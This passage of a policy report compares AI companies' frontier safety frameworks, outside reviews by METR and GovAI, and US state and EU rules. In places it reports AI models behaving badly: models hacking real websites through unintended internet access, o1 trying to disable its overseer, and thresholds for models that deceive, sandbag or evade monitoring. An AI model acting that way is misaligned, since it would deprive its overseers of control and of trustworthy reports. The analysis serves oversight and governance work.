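Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model has this kind of misalignment, and that safeguards normally prevent 90% of the harm. The remaining risk is 0.2% of the full harm (2% × 10%). But if the misalignment survived because the monitoring does not work on it, the safeguards might prevent only 20% of the harm, and the remaining risk would be 1.6% (2% × 80%), eight times as high. Anthropic recognises a related weakness, that several of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert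 abilities.

Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic would notice a problem. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz still agreed that "low" was a reasonable rating overall.

The most damaging disclosure was that the ASL-3 classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed the safeguards, until April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often not very thoroughly. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could spot the problem in the usual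 records.

Anthropic then used a model to search every message people had sent through these platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. This suggests that few people, if any, exploited the gap. But the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic had cited in February as proof that its policy worked, had been incomplete from the start.

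### What outside reviewers found

METR, which helped to develop the idea behind the policy, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". In August Anthropic rated that risk "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in this view than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

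In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

The terms of these reviews varied. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or removed any passage from it, but did neither. In November METR had much wider access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. It did so in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

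That concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase risk. But readers have to trust METR's summary of evidence they cannot see. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, and Mowshowitz urged it to request one next time.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the old promise had become unrealistic, because security against the most capable states might take years of paused development while less careful companies moved ahead. He also argued that the promise distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, so everyone had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed one. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he said he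 had felt this pressure.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it with reservations. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third. They had never thought a pause likely, and they valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover models the public cannot use.

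They also objected that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk will alarm people less than a company stopping work, and that other developers might cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in exchange. They wrote that Anthropic could have made firm promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. If collective action is the problem, they added, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation.

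Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent fully recursive self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Other critics felt misled. People had trusted Anthropic, and some had praised it, because they believed it would stop if it could not make a model safe. Karnofsky and others at the company could point out that the policy contained an exception and that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. But the policy made the promise in its opening sentence and put the exception in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression this gave. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a promise that it meant less strictly than many readers thought, even though it probably did not break the policy's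 rules by changing them.

More generally, Mowshowitz now expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, even though the point of an if-then commitment is to settle the response before anyone is under pressure. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants companies to put up with some real disadvantages before they change one.

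The evidence since February supports Karnofsky on candour. Anthropic raised its own risk ratings, disclosed the gap in its classifiers and described a model that nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote that he had been wrong. It is less clear that removing the penalty ended the pressure to reach reassuring conclusions, because METR still found Anthropic's February conclusions on automated research more reassuring than the evidence justified, and possibly its August ones too.

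In 2023 Anthropic tried to write down in advance what would make it stop. That was the old promise's main function, and candour also does not replace it. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under version 3.4, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to stop, unless one of the competitor scenarios applies.

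## How do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other companies set their thresholds?

Google DeepMind still describes dangerous abilities in advance and ties safeguards to each one, largely as Anthropic did until February 2026. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April and was still the newest version on the company's *Frontier Safety* page in late July. In October, the company applied the framework's levels to a new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

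Meta sets its thresholds by starting from a catastrophe and working backwards, xAI has set numerical limits on test results, and Microsoft grades each capability on a four-step scale.

### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.1 has five, given here in simplified wording. The security levels describe protection against theft of the model weights and follow the RAND scale, on which 5 is the strictest.

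| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks, enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with harm on the same scale | 2+ |
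| Research acceleration | Has already sped up AI development well beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Research automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

OpenAI defines its High level for biology by what a novice could do with the model's help. Google's misuse levels also depend on how much harm would follow. They refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%, it adds 20 expected deaths a year, even though the attack may never happen.

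Google does not make clear whether "severe" would describe the 10,000 deaths or the 20. It also gives no figures for severe harm, whereas OpenAI refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Google's wording makes testers consider the whole attack, including how many people might attempt it, not just the model's knowledge.

For hacking, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes estimating the cost of each step in a high-impact attack. As an invented example, an attack might have four steps that each cost $50,000 in skilled labour. A model that makes one step 90% cheaper reduces the total from $200,000 to $155,000, which probably brings in few new attackers. Making all four steps 90% cheaper reduces the total to $20,000, and many more criminals can afford the attack. A model could therefore score very well on a test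 of one hacking skill and still be well short of the critical capability level (CCL).

### Alert thresholds

Google assesses a new frontier model against the CCLs before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has improved enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Because a model could reach a CCL between assessments, Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each level.

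Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. When this happens, Google must analyse the risk and plan a response, which will usually involve safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may be to move the alert threshold instead.

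This is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but Google does not commit to publishing the old and new thresholds, so outsiders may be unable to check its reasons.

### Manipulation

Google added the manipulation level in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the level built on their research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google still labels it exploratory.

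OpenAI and Google may not disagree much about the facts. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI as having excluded persuasion because its harm is slow. Google also cites the "lower velocity" of the harm, along with the viability of social defences, but concludes only that manipulation does not justify very costly security for the model weights. I think Google's position is better, because slow harm is a good reason for a milder response but a weak reason to stop measuring the capability.

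Measuring it is difficult, though. In a natural test, volunteers would discuss a financial or medical choice with the model, and testers would compare their later beliefs and decisions with those of a control group. The result would depend on which choices the testers picked and how closely the volunteers resembled people with real money or health at stake. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to assessing Argon against this level and about two to the equivalent assessment for cybersecurity, which may reflect how unsettled the methods are.

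### AI research: a threshold a model crosses by being used

A model reaches Google's acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and this has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The level depends on an effect that has already happened, rather than on a skill such as answering virology questions.

For most risks, Google tests cautiously because attackers may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's testers did. But it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to automate AI research. To judge whether a model has reached the thresholds for AI research, it may therefore look at its own progress as well as benchmark scores. For example, it could compare how long similar projects took before and after its researchers started using a model, and check whether the time saved on coding led to better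 models sooner.

In October 2026 Google reported that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research end to end, which implies that it had not reached the acceleration level. Google also reported that some components of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved. Both can be true because faster coding, for example, does not shorten the wait for computing power.

Evidence from a company's real work is better than a score on a set of small programming tasks, and it avoids much of OpenAI's difficulty in translating test scores into the value of a "mid-career research engineer". But only Google has the records of its work, and the threshold takes effect late, because the model will have been in use for months before the company can show that progress has sped up. Google relies on the alert threshold for earlier warning.

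The automation level does not require the effect to have occurred, but "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model can replace at least one research team or every research team, and models might reach those two points years apart.

### Tracked Capability Levels and misalignment

The main addition in version 3.1 was a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Of the two TCLs so far, one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and closely resembles the CCL for the same subject. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, covers misalignment.

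Google had experimented with separate CCLs for misalignment, based on a model's ability to reason about its own goals and situation. Version 3.1 merged misalignment and AI research into a single category. The idea is that the danger begins when a model can understand its surroundings and get round basic oversight, and becomes severe if the model also does much of the company's research.

A model reaches the stealth level when, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google's definition thus includes the precautionary standard that OpenAI adopted in practice for biology. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from sensitive uses inside the company, such as building security systems or automating research. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It can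 also accept the risk because it judges the model very unlikely to be inclined to undermine human control. Google's framework therefore allows for evidence about what a model tends to do, which OpenAI's 2023 scorecard did not when o1 tried to disable its overseer.

In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the institute GovAI reviewed the framework and welcomed the lower tier because it lets Google manage risks before they become severe. The reviewer's main reservations were that the new governance section is thin and that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The reviewer also objected that Google does not explain what separates significant from severe harm, although that is the only real difference between its two levels for weapons. They called the stealth definition "notably vague" and could not tell which evaluations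 would decide whether a model met it.

The stealth definition matters more than the other. Testers could hide details of a monitoring system in a model's files and see whether the model finds and exploits them. But a model that fails such a test may have recognised that it was being tested, and "cannot rule out" doesn't specify how many failures would be reassuring. Depending on how cautious they are, readers could apply the level to almost any capable model or only to one that nearly escapes.

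### Security levels

Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended RAND's security level 2 for the misuse CCLs. Google has now raised this to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-threat team and a round-the-clock response service.

Google does not recommend stricter security for models that could help with weapons because it thinks the people who would gain most from that help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. States might well want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and judges that stricter security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends higher security levels for the research CCLs because a thief could use such a model to build even more powerful ones.

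These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google leaves itself ways to do less. It can judge its security adequate if its measures match what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. That is a serious decision to leave so open, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. Google stresses that the field as a whole would have to adopt level 4. Anthropic reached a similar position in February when it moved its strictest protections into a list of recommendations.

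### The safety case

Once a model reaches a CCL, Google must write a safety case before releasing it. This is an argument, in a form that someone else can assess, that safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. For misuse, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff build safeguards for the particular capability, such as refusal training, monitoring and checks on users' identity.
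2. They attack the safeguards and estimate how likely misuse is and how bad it would be.
3. They adjust the estimate for the size of the release, the record of past misuse and what other companies' models already offer.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. After release, staff update the case if incidents or new evidence undermine it.

A model that has reached only a TCL goes through a similar process but doesn't need a safety case. A model below every level needs neither the process nor a safety case, because Google defines its risk as acceptable. Whether a model skips both therefore depends on the tests used to place it below those levels.

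A model's risk can depend heavily on how widely a company releases it. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 Google first offered the model, which scored 88.2% on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, only to vetted cyber defenders. OpenAI had similarly restricted Astra's most advanced hacking functions seven weeks earlier.

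The third step also allows Google to consider other companies' models. If a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI has a similar clause but, unlike Google, promises to publicly acknowledge when it formally lowers its requirements for this reason.

It is also not always clear who takes the fourth step. OpenAI says that its chief executive decides and its board can overrule him. Google's governance section is one paragraph, and the GovAI reviewer pointed out that it does not identify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

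For misuse, these safeguards apply only to releases outside Google, but for the research and misalignment levels they also cover high-risk uses inside the company. Google can continue developing a model without them as long as security is adequate. A dangerous model in a test environment could therefore fall outside the deployment rules, as it could under OpenAI's rule on internal use.

### Meta: would this model make the difference?

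Meta sets its thresholds by working backwards from catastrophic outcomes. The version of its framework that METR included in its December 2025 comparison covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. For each, the framework listed catastrophic outcomes, then "threat scenarios" that could produce them.

One biological outcome is that known, medium-impact weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario under this outcome, small groups of such people can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. In other scenarios, well-resourced experts scale up production of a dangerous agent or develop a new one.

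These scenarios are more concrete than Google's "expected harm" because they describe what people could do with the model. The obvious test is therefore to give beginners a harmless laboratory procedure and see how many finish it. Meta's moderate and high levels depend on how much the model helps bring about a scenario. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one. If Meta cannot mitigate that risk, it stops development.

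The word "uniquely" is meant to exclude models that only repeat what is in a textbook. Taken literally, it may also exclude dangerous models. Suppose Meta and a rival each finish a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. An attacker could use either model, so neither uniquely enables an attack, and both companies could conclude that their models are below the critical level. If they had finished a year apart, the first model would have counted as critical and the second might not have, although both are equally dangerous.

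For biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, so a rival's reckless release does not move these thresholds. Both companies consider rivals' models when they judge safeguards, but at that stage they have to admit that their own model is dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta and xAI had each published or updated a fuller framework by the summer of 2026, so their earlier wording may no longer be in force.

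### xAI: a number to pass

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) sorts safety tests into three groups: the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies, and abilities that could be used for good or harm. To limit abuse, xAI relies heavily on the model refusing requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards against requests that would make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.

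In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI set numerical thresholds for two of these areas. A model was fit for deployment only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest in fewer than half of its tests on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. xAI used the MASK threshold for loss of control.

A company cannot easily reinterpret a 5% threshold after seeing a result of 7%, and an outsider with the same questions could repeat the test. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk has neither advantage.

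But a limit on how often a model answers dangerous questions measures its safeguards, not its capability. A weak model that answers 4% of weapons questions might give away nothing useful, while an expert-level model with the same score could give someone the missing step in making a weapon. Even with a low score, a persistent user may get an answer. If each request has an independent 4% chance of success, a user who makes 30 requests has about a 71% chance of getting at least one answer, though real attempts are not independent and a company may ban the user first.

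The result also depends on the questions, so a company that chooses its own test can meet almost any limit. Astra would have failed a 5% limit on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, but it would surely do better on blunt requests.

The limit for dishonesty is harder to defend, because a model that lies in 49% of the tests would pass. The limit may have been set at half simply because current models could achieve that, but then it has little to do with how much dishonesty is safe in a system that might escape control. MASK also tests honesty under only one kind of pressure, so a model could do well on it and still conceal a plan in a long task.

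METR noted that Magic, which develops coding models, also relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. It found no testing schedule from xAI and no commitment to draw out a model's full ability in tests. Without that commitment, a precise score may still be wrong. xAI also wrote only that it "may utilize" its thresholds, which weakens the main advantage of using numbers.

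### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical for three kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. This scale is close to the one OpenAI abandoned in April 2025. Microsoft chose verbal descriptions over numbers because they are more flexible while the science is still developing.

For weapons, a model's level depends on whom it helps and with what. A model is rated medium if it gives an expert with a doctorate some help with a known threat. It is rated high if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education, or helps an expert with a new threat. It is rated critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person, or helps an expert develop something new and highly dangerous.

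The definition of the lowest level, however, mixes what a model can do with what it is willing to do, a confusion OpenAI tried to remove in its rewrite. A model is low-risk if it gives only information that is already public or if it "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. The invented Alder-4 would qualify whenever its refusal training held, regardless of what it could do without that training. Microsoft's testers would presumably also test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, since METR counts Microsoft among the companies that commit to drawing out full capabilities.

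Amazon's design is simpler, with one critical threshold in each of three similar areas. When a model crosses one, the development team must apply safeguards. NVIDIA sorts models by capability, intended use and autonomy. This suits a company whose models often go into other firms' products, but it doesn't clearly define where a particular danger begins.

### China

None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison was Chinese. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were all absent, though Zhipu had promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit.

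In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also builds models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published the best-known Chinese framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It is a template that any developer could adopt. Besides misuse and loss of control, it covers accidents and broader social risks that most American frameworks omit.

Its two thresholds are a yellow line and a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can release it and keep monitoring it. Beyond the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. Assessors place a model in a zone by considering its capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and who might cause the harm. The same model can therefore be riskier as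 an agent with internet access than as a chatbot.

The laboratory applied the scheme to a range of recent models and found that none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and it could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. This shows that an outside body can apply one set of thresholds to many companies' models, which no company has much reason to do, but the framework commits only those who adopt it.

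### The designs compared

The companies also differ in whether reaching a threshold can halt deployment or development. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while NVIDIA and Magic had them only for development. METR's count included Anthropic's general promise to halt, which the company has since dropped.

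The table below uses the 2026 texts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and 2025 texts for the others.

| Company or body | Categories | Levels | Kind of threshold | What triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two: High and Critical | Described capability | High before deployment; Critical also during development |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Two thresholds for weapons, one for each other category | Described capability; for research, also the pace of progress | Crossing a threshold brings in the company's own plan; only the ASL-3 protections are firm |
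| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Five CCLs and two lower TCLs | Capability, linked to expected harm for misuse | Reaching a level, before external release and, for research and misalignment, high-risk internal use |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Three: moderate, high and critical | Help towards a threat scenario | Rising help; development stops if a critical risk cannot be mitigated |
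| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | One numerical limit for each | Benchmark result | Failing the limit before deployment |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyber operations; advanced autonomy | Four: low to critical | Described capability | The rating guides safeguards and deployment |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research | One for each | Described capability | Crossing the threshold |
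| NVIDIA | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion; unlawful discrimination at scale | No capability thresholds | Risk category based on capability, use and autonomy | The model's risk category |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Misuse; loss of control; accidents; systemic risks | Two lines: yellow and red | Capability, setting and source of threat | Yellow for stronger safeguards; red for suspension |

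## What does the law require a framework to contain?

California now requires the largest AI developers to write a frontier safety framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. All three states list the subjects a framework must cover but let the company decide what to promise about each. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. The Code is more demanding than the state laws. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, and a signatory may go ahead with a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable.

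### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The legislature mostly turned existing practice into law. It noted in its findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that the major developers had already made frameworks a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. METR had hoped for something like this in 2023, when it saw voluntary policies as preparation for regulation.

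SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (100 trillion trillion), counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Only developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. Smaller developers still have to publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

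- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far lower than OpenAI's. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but fall far short of the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the law's words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up through many small frauds.

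The definition excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't dismiss a danger because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers. The OpenAI, Google and Meta frameworks all allow that argument to some extent.

A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
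2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
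9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing risks from internal use, including from a model that gets round oversight.

The tenth item is valuable because several voluntary frameworks are weak on internal use. But the list contains no minimum standards. A company must have thresholds, for example, but can set them as high as it likes. It could probably satisfy the fifth item by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit.

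The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, which it can do in the system card.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Previously, a company that broke such a promise risked only its reputation. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The same penalty applies to materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

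The attorney general first has to find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law helps whistleblowers by banning retaliation against staff who work on these risks and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems. An earlier version also required outside audits, but only from 2030, which a California State Assembly analysis said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

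### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced the text with one much closer to California's law. The new version uses California's $500 million revenue test and cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

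Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also borrows heavily from California. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to build a "de facto" national standard this way. In June, OpenAI proposed putting the contents of all three laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

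| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| How the company must cover the ten subjects | Describe how it "approaches" them | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" them | Describe how it "approaches" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
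| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's wording leaves less room for companies to answer vaguely. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The office could therefore ask companies for more information without a new law.

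Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The company then publishes a redacted report within 30 days, and state officials receive the same redacted version.

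The lawyers at Akerman argued that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. The Illinois audit should help provide one. It also restores a kind of check that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025.

An Illinois auditor judges whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. Suppose the invented company Alder sets its biology threshold at 95% on a test where experts average 60%. The auditor can check that Alder ran the test properly and that the model scored below 95%. If so, Alder has complied with its framework, even if the threshold is far too high.

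### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it after consulting more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and show in other ways that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

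That chapter is about "systemic risk". The AI Act gives no number of deaths or dollars for this term. It means a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
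- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. For each of those four, a company must define measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. California does not require these forecasts.

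Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written and justified itself. It must include a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate a model's ability or safeguards that users get round. If the risk is not acceptable, the company cannot continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. This requirement is quite close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, although the Code does not set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

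The Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. It also receives a report on each model explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and it can challenge that reasoning. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code is also more specific about who should be in charge. A company can satisfy one measure by, among other things, assigning an executive who has no responsibility for research or products to monitor risk management. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, does not seem to qualify, but OpenAI could assign someone else or comply in another way.

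Signatories must also report a broader range of incidents than California requires. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. In California, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so a developer might not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt.

The AI Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them for new models since 2 August 2026 and will have it for older ones in 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover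 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than any of the American penalties.

### OpenAI's text for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is both the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI applies it to the Code's four named risks and describes three tiers for three of them. The table simplifies the wording.

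| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help no better than public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Lets small organisations operate on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
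| CBRN | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Harmful manipulation | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks but works below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Has about the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evades several kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and may escape human control without monitors reliably noticing |

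For cyber offence and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 are almost the same as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Tier 1 is a lower level of the kind OpenAI dropped in 2025. None of the CBRN tiers describes help with a nuclear or radiological weapon, despite the category's name.

OpenAI kept these capability levels even though it wrote High for attacks that could kill thousands of people, and the legal text covers attacks that could kill just over 50. A model below Tier 2 could plausibly contribute to the smaller attack, for example by giving a trained chemist modest help. OpenAI does not explain why the same level suits both.

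The legal text differs most from the Preparedness Framework on loss of control. It makes AI self-improvement, the third Tracked Category, one part of a wider risk that also includes deception and acting alone. The Preparedness Framework leaves sandbagging, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in its Research Categories, which have no thresholds. The legal text sets thresholds for such abilities, but OpenAI calls everything in these tiers except self-improvement "exploratory".

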